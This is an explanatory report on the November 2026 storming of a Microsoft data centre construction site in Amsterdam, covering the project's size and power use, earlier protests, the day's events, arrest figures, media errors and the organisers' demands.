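# The storming of the Microsoft data centre construction site in Amsterdam, November 2026

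## The data centre and the earlier protests against it

On Friday 6 November 2026, protesters forced their way onto the building site of a data centre for Microsoft on the Plimsollweg, in Amsterdam's western port area. Police cleared the site and arrested 218 people, all of whom were free by the next afternoon, according to Hart van Nederland's *Alle 218 aangehouden demonstranten bij datacentrum weer vrij* (2026). The action drew attention abroad because it took place during two days of protests against data centres across Europe and, as CNA's *Protesters break into Microsoft data centre site in Amsterdam* (2026) noted, came days after US midterm elections that brought in a wave of Democrats who promised to clamp down on them.

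### What a data centre is

A data centre is a building full of computers that store and process data for users elsewhere. On its page about its Dutch campus, Microsoft gives online classes, stored photos and games as examples of what people use data centres for, and counts hospitals, schools and governments among the users. The computers run day and night and turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, so they need cooling, which takes more electricity and often water. Most local disputes about data centres start with this use of electricity and water.

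The industry measures the size of data centres by power more than by floor space. A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use, so a building that draws one megawatt for an hour uses one megawatt-hour.

The Netherlands has a lot of data centres for a small country. The current affairs programme EenVandaag counted about 200 commercial ones in *Protest tegen 'stroomslurpend' Microsoft-datacenter, maar kunnen we zonder?* (2026), plus some 338 that companies, public bodies, hospitals and schools run for themselves. The technology expert Danny Mekic told the programme that the country started early and has long had some of the best internet connections in the world. Data centres used 4.6% of Dutch electricity in 2024, according to DutchNews' *Campaigners call for Amsterdam to pull plug on giant data centre* (2026).

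A hyperscale data centre is a very large one, usually serving a single big technology company. The building on the Plimsollweg is a hyperscale in that ordinary sense, and the people selling and building it have freely called it one. Dutch planning rules define the term more narrowly, by floor area and power together, and the government holds that the project falls outside that definition.

### Who owns it, who builds it and who rents it

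Microsoft will be the tenant of what press reports mostly call "Microsoft's data centre". The developer is Pure Data Centres Group (Pure DC), a British company that designs, builds and operates data centres and is backed by the investment firm Oaktree, according to Verdict. Pure DC holds the land on a long leasehold from the Port of Amsterdam, according to its *Pure Data Centres launches new Amsterdam data centre fully leased* (2025).

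Mona Keijzer, then housing minister, told the Tweede Kamer, the Dutch lower house, in January 2026 that the plans for the project dated from 2016 (*Vragen Grinwis*). Pure DC bought the development from the investment firm Tikehau Capital. Clifford Chance (2025), the law firm advising the seller, announced the deal on 19 December 2025.

Neither Clifford Chance nor Pure DC named the tenant that month; the law firm referred only to "a global tech company". The public learned that it was Microsoft from the newspaper NRC in January 2026, after the parties had signed the lease and years after the city had granted the building permit. According to Techzine's summary of the NRC article, Microsoft confirmed that it would be the sole user and said it does not normally disclose this.

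According to Microsoft (2025), its own data centres in the Netherlands are in Middenmeer, a village in the municipality of Hollands Kroon, in the north of North Holland. The first protest described below took place there, not in Amsterdam.

### How big it is

The design consists of three towers, each 85 metres high. Data centres are normally low and flat, and the small plot helps to explain why this one has towers. Pure DC's *Amsterdam Westpoort (AMS01)* lists 94,660 square metres of building on 5.68 acres (about 2.3 hectares) of land. Pure DC puts its investment at more than €1 billion and promises over 1,000 jobs during development, of which about 80 would be permanent once the building is complete.

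Each tower will hold 26 MW of data halls, the rooms where the computers stand, for a campus total of 78 MW. Techzine's *Pure DC invests 1.2B to build Amsterdam’s largest data center* calls it the biggest hyperscale data centre in the city by capacity. It is also large by European standards, with a capacity equal to about 7% of the 1,162 MW that the article says came into use across continental Europe in 2025.

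Other figures for the site are higher, mostly because 78 MW covers only the computers and leaves out cooling and other overheads. Clifford Chance describes a 100 MW site. The current housing minister, Elanor Boekholt-O'Sullivan, gave a grid connection of 33 MW per tower, or 99 MW in all, when answering written questions on 2 April 2026 in the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Kostić en Teunissen* (2026). Pure DC is aiming for a "power usage effectiveness" of 1.2, meaning that the whole building would draw 1.2 units of electricity for every unit that reaches the computers. At that ratio, the building would draw 93.6 MW, which is within the 99 MW connection.

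Press reports conflict on how much electricity the campus will use in a year. DutchNews' *Massive Amsterdam Microsoft data centre gets green light* (2026), citing NRC, compared its use with that of the city of Haarlem. Techzine, citing the same article, compared it with that of all the households in Haarlem. On the day of the occupation, Gore-Langton (2026), also citing NRC, wrote in *Activists occupy site of Microsoft data centre in Amsterdam* that it would use as much as the whole of Amsterdam. Nathan Timmer, a spokesman for the protesters, told AFP that it would use as much as all of Amsterdam's households combined, in remarks published in eNCA's *Dutch activists invade site of Microsoft's planned data centre* (2026).

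Amsterdam has more than five times as many inhabitants as Haarlem, so these cannot all be right. The minister's answer allows a rough check. A campus drawing 99 MW every hour of the year would use about 867 million kilowatt-hours (0.87 terawatt-hours). Amsterdam's households use 869 million, according to DutchNews in August. Timmer's comparison is therefore almost exact, but only as a maximum, since it assumes that the campus uses its full connection all year. Gore-Langton's version also includes the city's shops, offices and industry, so it is too high on any assumption. It is probably a mistake, since the other two summaries of the NRC article both refer to Haarlem. The comparison with Haarlem's households would mean that the campus uses about a fifth of its connection on average, which seems low for a building that one tenant has rented in full. Actual use will probably be somewhere between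 that of Haarlem's households and that of Amsterdam's, but nobody outside the two companies can say where until the building is running.

The amount of electricity matters because Amsterdam's grid is full. According to Techzine, 591 customers of the grid operator Liander were waiting for a new or heavier connection at the start of 2026, and the shortage was set to last at least another ten years and threatened to delay 30,000 homes. The data centre is not in that queue because, as Boekholt-O'Sullivan told parliament, it contracted its capacity before the grid operator declared congestion and set up a waiting list. She also conceded that a data centre of this kind will always affect what else can connect. Cancelling it would not necessarily let the 30,000 homes connect, because that depends on which homes they are and where they would connect to the grid, as Keijzer had argued in January.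 Still, the data centre's effect on other connections explains why objections to it so quickly become objections about housing.

### The state of construction

When Pure DC announced the project in December 2025, the private substation that will power the towers was already built and live. Work on the data halls was due to begin in January 2026, and by the autumn construction had risen some way above ground. *Tientallen actievoerders op bouwplaats Microsoft-datacentrum* (2026), a report by the Dutch news agency ANP in Dagblad010, mentions a crane, scaffolding and concrete foundations, and AFP saw walls under construction. Techzine expected the campus to open in phases from 2028.

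So what the protesters entered in November was a building site. There was no service there to interrupt, and no customer's data.

### One site under several names

Sources give four different locations for the building site. Pure DC and Gore-Langton place it in Westpoort, while AFP places it in Sloterdijk, as DutchNews did in August. Hart van Nederland's *ME grijpt in bij bezetting bouwplaats datacentrum Microsoft* (2026) places it in Amsterdam-West, and Monterie's *Bouw Amsterdams Microsoft-datacenter verstoord* (2026) places it in the Houthavens.

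These are neighbouring or overlapping parts of north-west Amsterdam. Westpoort is the harbour district, and Sloterdijk is the business area around the railway station at its edge. The Houthavens is a former timber port that is now largely housing, and West is the borough alongside. Reporters seem to have used whichever name they thought readers would know. The street is a better guide to the location, since the minister's answer and the ANP reports all give it as the Plimsollweg.

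The American company Equinix plans a separate campus, easily confused with the Microsoft data centre, of four 60-metre data towers in Amsterdam-Zuidoost, on the other side of the city. More than 500 people had joined a campaign against the Equinix campus by August 2026. DutchNews compared that campus's electricity use, too, with that of all Amsterdam's households.

### Middenmeer, August 2025

The first protest was about the Israeli military's use of Microsoft servers, not about the Plimsollweg. In early August 2025 The Guardian, the Israeli-Palestinian +972 Magazine and the Hebrew-language Local Call reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing intercepted Palestinian phone calls on Microsoft servers in the Netherlands. Members of Geef Tegengas ("Push Back"), a Dutch direct-action group, then climbed onto the roof of a Microsoft data centre near Middenmeer and lit flares,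 while others blocked access to the site. Arab News' *Dutch activists scale Microsoft data center roof over Israeli military use* (2025) reported the protest on 11 August but did not give the number of protesters or mention arrests.

The group demanded that employees stop work until all the Israeli intelligence material was off the servers. Arab News does not record anyone doing so. Microsoft announced in September that it had ended the service in question to the Israeli defence ministry, but there is little reason to credit the rooftop protesters, because the press investigation had come before the protest and had already reached parliament.

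### The Plimsollweg, 12 June 2026

Ten months later, on the morning of Friday 12 June 2026, Geef Tegengas activists occupied the building site on the Plimsollweg in Amsterdam. In November, ANP reported that "dozens" of activists had occupied and blocked the site. Some of them also take part in protests by Extinction Rebellion, an international climate movement known for civil disobedience, according to NRC, as cited by Monterie.

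The activists still accused Microsoft of storing data for the Israeli army, but they now had other grievances too. They said the company also stored data for ICE, the US immigration enforcement agency. They argued that the data centre was holding up tens of thousands of homes by taking scarce grid capacity, and they objected to the water it would use. Their audience had also changed. Monterie, writing for the IT trade magazine Computable, describes the actions as an attempt to influence Amsterdam's city politics. This makes sense, since the building still needed years of work, its permits came from local and provincial authorities, and a strike call to employees would have been pointless at a site with no servers.

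The immediate result was a disrupted day of construction. Monterie mentions no arrests, and the work went on afterwards.

### Extinction Rebellion, July 2026

Extinction Rebellion acted at the same site about a month later. The trade site ServerNews, relaying a report by The Register, described the action on 19 July in *Экоактивисты забросали кислотными «бомбочками» строящийся ЦОД Microsoft в Нидерландах* (2026). The activists went further than an occupation and set out to damage the unfinished structure. Their declared aim was to weaken its concrete and steel over time, but this is not evidence that the building suffered lasting harm.

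DutchNews independently confirms the group involved and its target. In August it reported, in a single sentence, that Geef Tegengas and Extinction Rebellion had both demonstrated that summer against the Microsoft project in Sloterdijk. It did not mention the damage, any arrests or the number of participants.

Extinction Rebellion's stated reasons were broader than those of the June occupation and had less to do with Amsterdam. ServerNews reports the movement as saying that data centres and AI worsen the climate crisis, take away people's work, steal creative content and are partly to blame for deaths. The movement said more actions would follow, and in November it joined the action that Geef Tegengas had called on the Plimsollweg.

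## What happened on 6 November 2026

Protesters entered the Plimsollweg site some time before noon and held it for several hours. Police began clearing it shortly after 3 p.m. and made most of their arrests then. Much of the published detail comes from two sources, ANP's reporting from the scene and what the Amsterdam police said that evening. Dutch and foreign newspapers and websites reprinted or translated both, so several articles that agree may all rely on the same source.

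### The stop on the way

The day's first known incident took place away from the site. According to the police, officers stopped demonstrators heading for the Plimsollweg and found an angle grinder, climbing gear and other items, which the police believed they meant to use to get into the site. Nieuws.nl's *Politie houdt 150 tot 200 demonstranten aan bij datacentrum* (2026), an ANP report from 18:44, gives the fullest account of the incident. Officers asked several times for the equipment, which the police said led to resistance and then to confrontations.

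Such a stop, called a *staandehouding* in Dutch, is not an arrest, so the people stopped are not included in the arrest figures unless officers arrested them later. Hart van Nederland also reports that the group was on its way to the designated demonstration site. The mayor had banned the occupation.

The police did not say what time the stop took place. According to Gore-Langton, the public broadcaster NOS reported a confrontation between police and activists in the morning, but this could have been the stop or a later confrontation at the fence.

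### Over and through the fence

Activists gathered and marched arm in arm before they broke in, Sterling (2026) reported in *Activists breach Microsoft data centre construction site as protests spread in Europe*. Nobody has said whether these marchers were the people the police had stopped.

Protesters were inside the site by midday. At 12:03, Drimble's *Protest tegen datacenter loopt uit de hand* (2026) reported that protesters were breaking through the fence, several arrests had been made, and several vans of the Mobiele Eenheid (ME), the Dutch riot police, were at the scene. Dagblad010 published ANP's report at 12:17. ANP's reporter saw that some people had climbed the fence and that there was a hole in it. While people were still climbing, riot police used batons and pepper spray to control those left outside. The caption of a photograph by ANP's Koen van Weel, which Gore-Langton used,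 also mentions pepper spray.

There were probably two clashes that morning, one over the equipment and one at the fence. Only the police have described how the first began, but a journalist saw part of the second.

### The occupation and the demonstration outside

Inside, people climbed the scaffolding and a crane, where they hung a banner reading "down with datacentre, fuck AI". They sprayed slogans on the concrete. Corder and Naishadham (2026) report in *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam*, written for the Associated Press (AP), that some set off flares. Gore-Langton mentions Palestinian flags and places activists on "the roof of the construction", which must mean the top of whatever had been built so far.

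At a separate demonstration outside the fence, supporters of Fossielvrij NL, a Dutch climate campaign group, shouted "You are not alone" to the people inside, according to Hart van Nederland. Anke Bakker, who leads the Partij voor de Dieren (Party for the Animals) on Amsterdam's city council, attended the demonstration. Joop's *Groot protest tegen bouw Microsoft-datacenter Amsterdam, ME gebruikt pepperspray* quotes a report in the newspaper Het Parool that observers from Amnesty International were also present.

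The site was still occupied around three o'clock, van Harten (2026) reported in *Demonstratie bij datacenter in aanbouw in Sloterdijk, terrein bezet* for the neighbourhood paper De Westkrant. That leaves a gap of about three hours between the break-in and the clearance. According to Gore-Langton's summary of NOS, the police surrounded the activists and then allowed the demonstration to continue, which may explain the gap. If these activists were the people inside the fence, the police contained the occupation first and ended it later, but they could equally have been the group stopped on its way.

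### The clearance

ANP reported at 15:18 that the riot police were moving in. They pushed demonstrators back with their shields, and an officer with a megaphone warned people that they risked arrest unless they left the site or went home. The demonstrators chanted "Free, free Palestine" and called for an end to the bombing. They also shouted that nobody had the right to silence them.

Some of them left voluntarily. Police arrested the others on suspicion of trespass (*huisvredebreuk*, the Dutch offence of unlawfully entering or staying in a home, closed premises or enclosed land). Three city buses took them to a cell complex in Amsterdam, a police spokesperson told ANP.

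The arrests were still going on when Hart van Nederland updated its article at 16:59. ABC News' *Protesters break into Microsoft data center site in Amsterdam* (2026), an early version of the AP report last updated at 17:12 Amsterdam time, cites local media as saying that police were escorting activists off the site while some remained. By 18:44 the police had an estimate of the total. The last person therefore probably left in the late afternoon or early evening, although no report gives the exact time.

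### How many people took part

The published figures range from "dozens" to "several hundred". Much of the spread comes from counting different groups at different times.

| Reported | Source | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Friday 12:17 | Dagblad010 (ANP) | Dozens | People inside the fence |
| Friday 12:17 | Dagblad010 (ANP) | About 30 | Activists still outside, whom riot police were controlling |
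| Friday, about 15:00 | Van Harten | Hundreds | Everyone demonstrating on the Plimsollweg |
| Friday, about 15:00 | Van Harten, citing the organisers | About 200 | People inside the fence; officers there thought fewer |
| Friday 15:21 | Sterling | More than 100 | People who gathered and marched before the break-in |
| Friday, by 16:59 | Hart van Nederland (ANP) | About 50 | Fossielvrij NL supporters outside |
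| Friday, by 16:59 | Hart van Nederland, citing the police | Dozens | People refusing to leave, whom police were arresting |
| Friday 18:44 | Nieuws.nl, citing the police | 150 to 200 | Arrests, first estimate |
| Saturday morning | eNCA (AFP) | Several hundred | People said to have occupied the site |
| Saturday 16:49 | Hart van Nederland (ANP) | 218 | Arrests, final figure |

The figure of 218 arrests is the best of these, because the police had to process everyone they arrested. But it leaves out the occupiers who walked off when told to, and it may include people arrested outside the fence, since some arrests came as early as noon. If all of the roughly 30 people whom ANP saw outside at midday were among the 218, about 190 people were arrested inside. Together with those who left voluntarily, this suggests that roughly 200 people or more entered the site, so the organisers' figure looks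 about right and the officers' guess too low.

"Dozens" (in Dutch *tientallen*, literally "tens") is imprecise, but it would not normally describe 200 people. At 12:17 the word may have been accurate, or a reporter may have been able to see only that many people from the street. The police were still using it that afternoon while putting people on three buses, but less than two hours later they estimated at least 150 arrests.

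AFP's "several hundred" fits the total number of protesters better than the number who occupied the site, since a reporter could fairly describe two hundred people inside and fifty or more outside as hundreds. Joop, an opinion site of the broadcaster BNNVARA, reported that Friday that hundreds of activists were blocking the site and only a few dozen tried to get in. It cited the news site NU.nl for the clash at the fence. Joop's numbers may be right for the moment of the break-in, but they cannot be right for the afternoon, given how many people the police then arrested for trespass.

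### Did the activists hand over the tools?

Reports of the stop give different impressions of how the violence started. According to ANP, the demand for the tools set off the first clash. Tom's Hardware's *Hundreds arrested after Microsoft data center protest turns violent*, published on 8 November, reports that the police seized the tools and let the group go on to protest peacefully, after which some members entered the site "with violence".

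Both versions come from the Amsterdam police. Tom's Hardware used a machine translation of a police Facebook post, and ANP used what the police had reported on the Friday evening. The most likely reading is that both are true, and that officers demanded the tools, met resistance, eventually took them and then let the group continue. ANP would then have left out the outcome of the stop, and Tom's Hardware the struggle. NOS's mention of a confrontation followed by permission to continue would fit this reading, if it concerns the same incident.

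ANP's reporter saw people getting in with equipment they had brought, so the police do not seem to have taken all the activists' equipment before they reached the fence. Either the officers missed some of it, or other activists arrived by another route with their own. Neither account establishes that the group the police stopped also broke in, so that group may not be to blame for the break-in.

None of these reports includes the protesters' account of the stop. The police did not specify what they meant by "resistance", which could be anything from refusing to open a bag to hitting an officer.

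### Damage and suspected theft

The police said that demonstrators had forced their way onto the site and committed acts of vandalism, and that some of those arrested were carrying items presumably stolen from it. ANP reported the vandalism in the conditional, as Dutch journalists usually do with claims they have not verified.

ANP's reporter saw the hole in the fence and graffiti on the concrete foundations, and AFP described anti-Microsoft messages on walls under construction. Nobody has published a list of other damage or a repair bill. None of the coverage mentions an attempt to weaken the structure, like the one Extinction Rebellion made in July.

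The theft claim is vaguer, as no report identifies the items, their value or how many people had them. Drimble's *Aangehouden demonstranten bij datacenterprotest Amsterdam weer vrij* (2026) does report that the police kept one person overnight because of theft. That is some evidence that the police took the suspicion seriously in at least one case, but not that protesters looted the site.

### Errors in the coverage

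The most misleading error is about the date. Tom's Hardware reported the arrests and then called the protest a "continuation" of an action that had started "last Friday", when protesters breached the site. This wrongly suggests a break-in on Friday and a second confrontation, with 150 to 200 arrests, over the weekend.

There was only one storming. The details in the Tom's Hardware article (the tools, the forced entry, the suspected stolen goods and the estimate of 150 to 200 arrests) all match the police account that Nieuws.nl carried on Friday evening. Hart van Nederland's report on the releases, from Saturday afternoon, gave the final count and mentioned no new action. By then, the estimate in Tom's Hardware was a day out of date.

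This mistake is easy to make because Stop Dirty Data Centres, the coalition behind the European protests, had called for two days of action, so a second day in Amsterdam would have been unsurprising. Drimble's repost of a news item about the releases also adds to the confusion. It appeared half an hour after midnight on Sunday 8 November and refers to people arrested "yesterday". The text was evidently written on Saturday, so "yesterday" meant Friday, but the Sunday date makes it look like Saturday.

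Tom's Hardware also reported that people were protesting against the use of fossil fuel generators to power data centres. In its statement, as Joop quotes it, Geef Tegengas objects to the power of big technology companies, in addition to its earlier complaints about electricity and about whose data Microsoft stores. The quoted statement does not mention generators.

Accounts differ on who went in. AFP, in a report on eNCA, said both Geef Tegengas and Fossielvrij NL entered the site. ANP, which had someone there, reported that the people inside were from Geef Tegengas and that Fossielvrij NL's supporters were outside the fence. AFP may have misread the police, who said both groups were involved in the demonstration but not that both had entered. Individual Fossielvrij NL supporters could still have climbed in unnoticed.

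Gore-Langton gives another version, in which Geef Tegengas organised the action but "other groups turned up and some stormed the site". Other activists may well have joined in, but Geef Tegengas treated the occupation as its own. Its spokesman, Timmer, told the local broadcaster AT5 that protesters were occupying the site to try to stop construction, and promised more protests until it stopped.

Finally, AFP wrote that the occupation halted work for the day, while ANP wrote that no work was taking place on the site that Friday. ANP did not say why. The builders may have planned no work that day, in which case the protesters stopped nothing. The contractor may also have kept workers away because of the protest, which the authorities knew about in advance, since the mayor had banned it. In that case, the prospect of the protest stopped a day's work before anyone broke in.

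## Who organised the protests and what they wanted

Geef Tegengas organised the occupation of the Plimsollweg site. Fossielvrij NL organised the demonstration outside the fence and announced it in advance as a show of support for the occupation. Both took place on the first of two days of action that the Stop Dirty Data Centres coalition had called across Europe. The three groups had much the same complaints about data centres, but Geef Tegengas wanted none built anywhere, while Fossielvrij NL and the coalition asked for a pause.

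### Two events at one fence

Geef Tegengas began recruiting at least two and a half weeks before the 6 November protest. On 20 October, the activist site Doorbraak posted a notice, *6 november, Amsterdam* (Krebbers, 2026), which quotes the group telling readers that it needed their help to stop Microsoft's "mega data centre". The group called the event a "mass action". The notice gave a date and a city but no time or address, and referred readers to a Telegram channel for updates.

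Fossielvrij NL was much more open about its plans. It posted a listing, *Supportdemo Stop Nieuwe Datacenters*, on the activist events calendar Wat kan ik doen?, inviting people to the Plimsollweg from noon to two o'clock, where lecturers from the University of Amsterdam would hold a "teach-in" on data centres, democracy and AI. In the same listing, Fossielvrij wrote that it supported Geef Tegengas's action. The break-in was under way by noon, so some supporters probably arrived while others were still climbing the fence.

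Several other groups joined the demonstration. A photo caption in The Firewall's *Datahonger van Big Tech leidt ook in Nederland tot meer datacenters* (2026) lists Extinction Rebellion, the campaigning platform DeGoedeZaak, the digital rights group Leitmotiv, Scientists for Future and Actiegroep ZO. Actiegroep ZO is apparently from Amsterdam-Zuidoost, where residents are fighting the Equinix campus. Extinction Rebellion probably had people both inside and outside the site fence, since Gore-Langton reports that it joined Geef Tegengas's action and that some activists belong to both groups.

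Geef Tegengas blockades infrastructure, ports and building sites to protest against fossil fuels, capitalism, military expansion and large technology projects, according to a report by the German news agency dpa reposted in InternetUA's *У Нідерландах затримали до 200 учасників протесту проти будівництва дата-центру Microsoft* (2026).

### "Pro-Palestinian activists"

ANP identified the occupiers as members of Geef Tegengas, but DutchNews called them "pro-Palestinian activists". AP wrote that pro-Palestinian activists "also joined" the demonstrations, which implies that they were a separate group.

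ANP was right about the group, but the label "pro-Palestinian" is also accurate, if incomplete, as the flags and chants on the Plimsollweg showed. The group's protest at Middenmeer in August 2025 was about Israeli surveillance of Palestinians, and members also locked themselves to a pole near the entrance, as Common Dreams (2025) reported. CIVICUS's *Microsoft is actively enabling the oppression of Palestinians*, a 2025 interview with Timmer, introduces the group as one that works on corporate accountability and human rights.

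But the label "pro-Palestinian activists" leaves out most of the reasons the protesters occupied the site. The October call gave five reasons for opposing the data centre, only one of which concerned armies, and it did not mention Israel or Gaza. The group also recruited people with a claim about household electricity. AP's "also joined" may refer to other people who came mainly because of Gaza, and there could well have been some, but no report names a separate Palestinian solidarity group.

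### Geef Tegengas's case

Geef Tegengas's central argument is that data centres extend large technology companies' control over other people's data. In the statement that Joop quotes, the group accepts the usual defence that hospitals, schools and payment systems depend on data centres. But the internet already runs on a handful of firms, among them Google, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft. These firms hold the data, influence what information people see and, according to the group, can "pull the plug" whenever that brings them money or power. The group sees the usefulness of the services as part of the problem, because each new data centre deepens people's dependence on these firms.

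The group also argues that data centres serve mass surveillance and violence, and repeats its accusation that Microsoft hosts data for the Israeli army and ICE. Timmer told AFP, in the report on eNCA, that the Amsterdam building would "facilitate AI warfare". What Microsoft has hosted elsewhere does not show whether it would use this building for military customers.

Between them, the October call and Timmer repeated the local complaints from June about electricity, delayed homes and water. The call also objected to the "blood minerals" in the hardware, which the group says are mined under horrific conditions in the Global South.

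These points reinforce each other. One foreign company has rented the whole building, so it decides what runs there and takes most of the profit, while the city gives up scarce grid capacity and gets about 80 permanent jobs. Someone who doubts the claims about warfare can still object to that exchange. Timmer made a similar point to AFP, describing "so many struggles that come together in this data centre".

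He also overstated the case when he told AP that the building's only uses would be "AI slop", warfare, surveillance and genocide. Nobody outside Microsoft knows what will run there. The group was more careful in its own statement, where it wrote that data centres are *not only* for e-mail and hospitals, conceding that they are partly for those things. This fits poorly with the slogan at the end of its October call, "Nowhere a data centre!" Concern about dependence on American companies does not have to lead to opposing all data centres, either. Nikolas Becker of the German Informatics Society told Turki (2026), in *Taking on AI, capitalism and ecological harm*, that Europe needs to build data centres to keep its sovereignty, though it should first work out what it wants to use AI for. Someone who fears that Microsoft could cut off its services might reasonably want more data centres under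 European control.

### What the coalition asked for

The coalition demands an immediate moratorium on large data centres in Europe. Stop Dirty Data Centres wants local, national and European governments to pause construction until people have decided democratically what would make AI and data centres serve the public. It cites nine kinds of harm. Some are familiar concerns about energy, housing and water. Others, such as noise, respiratory disease, poor job creation and the effect of chatbots on mental health, did not appear in Geef Tegengas's call.

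All five of Geef Tegengas's reasons have a counterpart in the coalition's list. This includes the military one, as the coalition also objects that data centres provide computing for "battlefields abroad". *Aktivisták hatoltak be a Microsoft épülő adatközpontjának területére Amszterdamban* (Haász, 2026), summarising The Guardian, nevertheless described the occupation as partly separate from the campaign against data centres because the occupiers also protested against Microsoft's services to the Israeli army and ICE. Geef Tegengas and the coalition did differ in emphasis, but they differed more clearly in method.

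A pause is also easier to defend than a permanent ban, because its supporters do not have to show that the Netherlands can do without new data centres. But some of the coalition's organisers want to stop building altogether. Max Schulze, the director of Leitmotiv, told Turki that only about 30% of data centre capacity in the Netherlands is in use, and asked why anyone would build more. If the figure is right, it is a good reason to ask developers for evidence that more capacity is needed. Even then, the unused 70% might not be able to replace the Plimsollweg building, because it may belong to other companies, be in the wrong place or serve as a reserve for busy periods.

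Mekic, the technology expert, gave EenVandaag a different argument for restraint. More data centres make computing cheaper, so people use more of it, and some of the demand that seems to justify new buildings therefore comes from earlier ones. Mekic suggested charging large users more for electricity, which would address the same problem without a moratorium.

In the Netherlands, Fossielvrij turned the coalition's demand into a petition to the housing minister, Boekholt-O'Sullivan. *Stop nieuwe datacenters!* calls for a pause in the construction of all data centres, including those that already have permits, until a public debate has taken place. According to DutchNews.nl (2026), Amsterdam's 2025 moratorium on new data centres and extensions did not stop projects that were further along. A national moratorium with the same exemption would not stop the Microsoft building on the Plimsollweg.

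The coalition and Fossielvrij are clearer about the environmental harm than about the limits they would accept. The coalition objects to data centres that run on fossil fuels and to the use of fresh water for cooling during heatwaves, but its call sets no maximum for either. Fossielvrij asks companies to measure and publish their energy and water use, emissions and land use. This seems a sensible first step, because one demonstrator told EenVandaag that they had come because the figures for electricity and water were unavailable.

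### Did the public have a say?

The complaint about public consultation is partly right. The regional environment agency, Omgevingsdienst Noordzeekanaalgebied, granted the permit for the second of the three towers on 15 July 2025. *Vergunning verleend* (2025), its published decision, records that nobody had submitted views against the draft. Opponents then had until 17 September to appeal.

The legal foundation PILP sent a letter on behalf of five organisations, including Leitmotiv and DeGoedeZaak, raising concerns about the towers' environmental permits. The letter was dated 10 December, according to the government's answers to the Tweede Kamer, and the period for appealing against the second tower's permit had ended twelve weeks earlier. The letter led to questions in parliament but did not halt construction.

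Dylan Bakker, a Zuidoost resident and former local politician, read in Het Parool in July 2026 that the Equinix campus would need 1.1 billion litres of drinking water a year. He urged people on Instagram to object to the draft permit. The Firewall reported that the environment agency had received more than 400 formal objections by the 17 August deadline.

The Dutch procedure gives the public a chance to object, and people use it when they hear about a project in time. The applicant for the second tower on the Plimsollweg was a company called FalconConnect 2 B.V., and the public did not learn that Microsoft was the tenant until January 2026. The authorities did offer consultation, but it worked badly because the notice gave residents so little reason to take an interest.

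### Did the coalition call for the break-in?

The coalition Stop Dirty Data Centres called for protests on 6 and 7 November, but did not ask anyone in its call to enter a building site. It invited groups to register their own actions, which it showed on a map. Below the map on the Dutch version of its site, *Stop Smerige Datacenters*, the coalition says that it is not responsible for the listed events and that it is committed to non-violence.

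This gave the coalition some distance from whatever local groups did, but it was not a condemnation. Turki describes the Amsterdam action as part of the campaign and illustrates the article with a picture of protesters on the roof, credited to Stop Dirty Data Centres. The coalition probably would not have supplied the photograph if it had wanted nothing to do with the occupation. The coalition's coordinator, Owen Espley, spoke to AP on the day about the gap between the public and leaders who were "buying into the hype about AI", and AP quotes no criticism of the break-in from him.

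Activists often count occupations as non-violent if nobody attacks people, though the data centre industry does not, so the commitment to non-violence does not show whether the coalition approved of the occupation. The most defensible description is that the coalition provided the occasion for the occupation, which Geef Tegengas planned and Fossielvrij openly supported without taking part as an organisation.

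### The two days across Europe

The organisers told AP that events would take place in 15 countries. The Firewall counted 44 places, and Tom's Hardware's *Protesters storm Microsoft AI data center construction site* counted 85 actions. Both figures could be right if some places had several events. Turki reports that more than 100 groups belonged to the coalition, which grew out of smaller efforts. Around the start of March, British groups had held days of action under the same name, with public teach-ins and a march, according to Global Action Plan's *campaigners unite to stop dirty data centres* (2026).

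Most of the events were small. About a dozen people stood in front of a data centre on the edge of Berlin on the Friday, and Haász mentions smaller protests in Bristol, Warsaw and Zagreb. A conference in Berlin the next day drew more than 130 people, from groups that use blockades and sabotage to groups that lobby local councils.

Geef Tegengas called its action Europe's first mass demonstration against large data centres, according to dpa. More than 1,000 people had already gathered in Milan on 10 October to demand a moratorium in Italy, so the claim is doubtful if it covers any large protest. The group probably meant mass civil disobedience, and the claim may be true of that.

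### What could the occupation achieve?

The occupation did very little to achieve Timmer's aim of stopping construction. No work was under way that Friday, so the builders lost a day at most. That is about 0.2% of the roughly 500 working days between the planned start on the data halls and the first opening in 2028. To delay the project by a year this way, the group would need to repeat the occupation about 250 times, and police arrested 218 people the first time.

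Repeated occupations could cost Pure DC money for guards, fencing and repairs, and might make developers hesitate before starting another site. But this site already has a tenant and an investment of more than €1 billion, so extra security would have to cost an enormous amount to make abandoning it worthwhile.

Politics is a more promising route because attention counts for more there than lost working days, and the occupation was better at attracting attention. *Aktivister bröt sig in i Microsofts datacenter* (Stenlund, 2026) told Swedish readers that the action had put Europe in the spotlight after months of resistance in the United States. AP, AFP and dpa also covered it, and AP gave the protest in Berlin two short paragraphs under a headline about Amsterdam. The occupation was not the only reason for the coverage, since the US midterm elections had made data centres topical that week,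 but a dozen people with placards would not have received the same coverage.

EenVandaag used the occupation to ask whether the country could do without such data centres, and had Mekic explain how splitting the permit across three towers had helped this one get approved. Other outlets mostly reported the arrests.

Reports from the first few days afterwards mention no halt to construction and no new decision by the city council. Either would have been surprising so soon, since the June occupation had not stopped the work and Amsterdam's moratorium on new data centres predates both actions. The remaining demand, that the authorities stop a project with permits, a lease and a grid contract, is harder to meet because doing so would probably expose them to a large claim for compensation.

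### Does a break-in cost public support?

The Dutch data centre trade association condemned the occupation. Its director, Stijn Grove, told EenVandaag that "violent actions" were unacceptable and contributed nothing to constructive dialogue or public safety. The association said it was always willing to discuss the sector's role, on the basis of facts and with respect for democracy.

Grove has an obvious interest in shifting the argument from data centres to their opponents' behaviour, but critics of data centres could share the worry. Their cause is already fairly popular. In a European poll from October 2025, 73% of respondents wanted governments to set clear criteria for distributing energy, and respondents consistently ranked data centres last for power during a shortage, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Summary of Data Centre Polling in Europe, October 2025* (2025). The movement could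 lose some of that sympathy if people come to associate it with cut fences and stolen goods.

The same figures can support the activists. If most people already agree, the obstacle is politicians who do not act on that view, as Espley's remark about a "gulf" implies. Making the issue hard to ignore would then matter more than winning over a few more people. Timmer answered more bluntly, promising to keep protesting until construction stops. The poll does not show how the Dutch public reacted to this break-in, since it was a year old and its questions about power in a shortage do not measure support for occupations.

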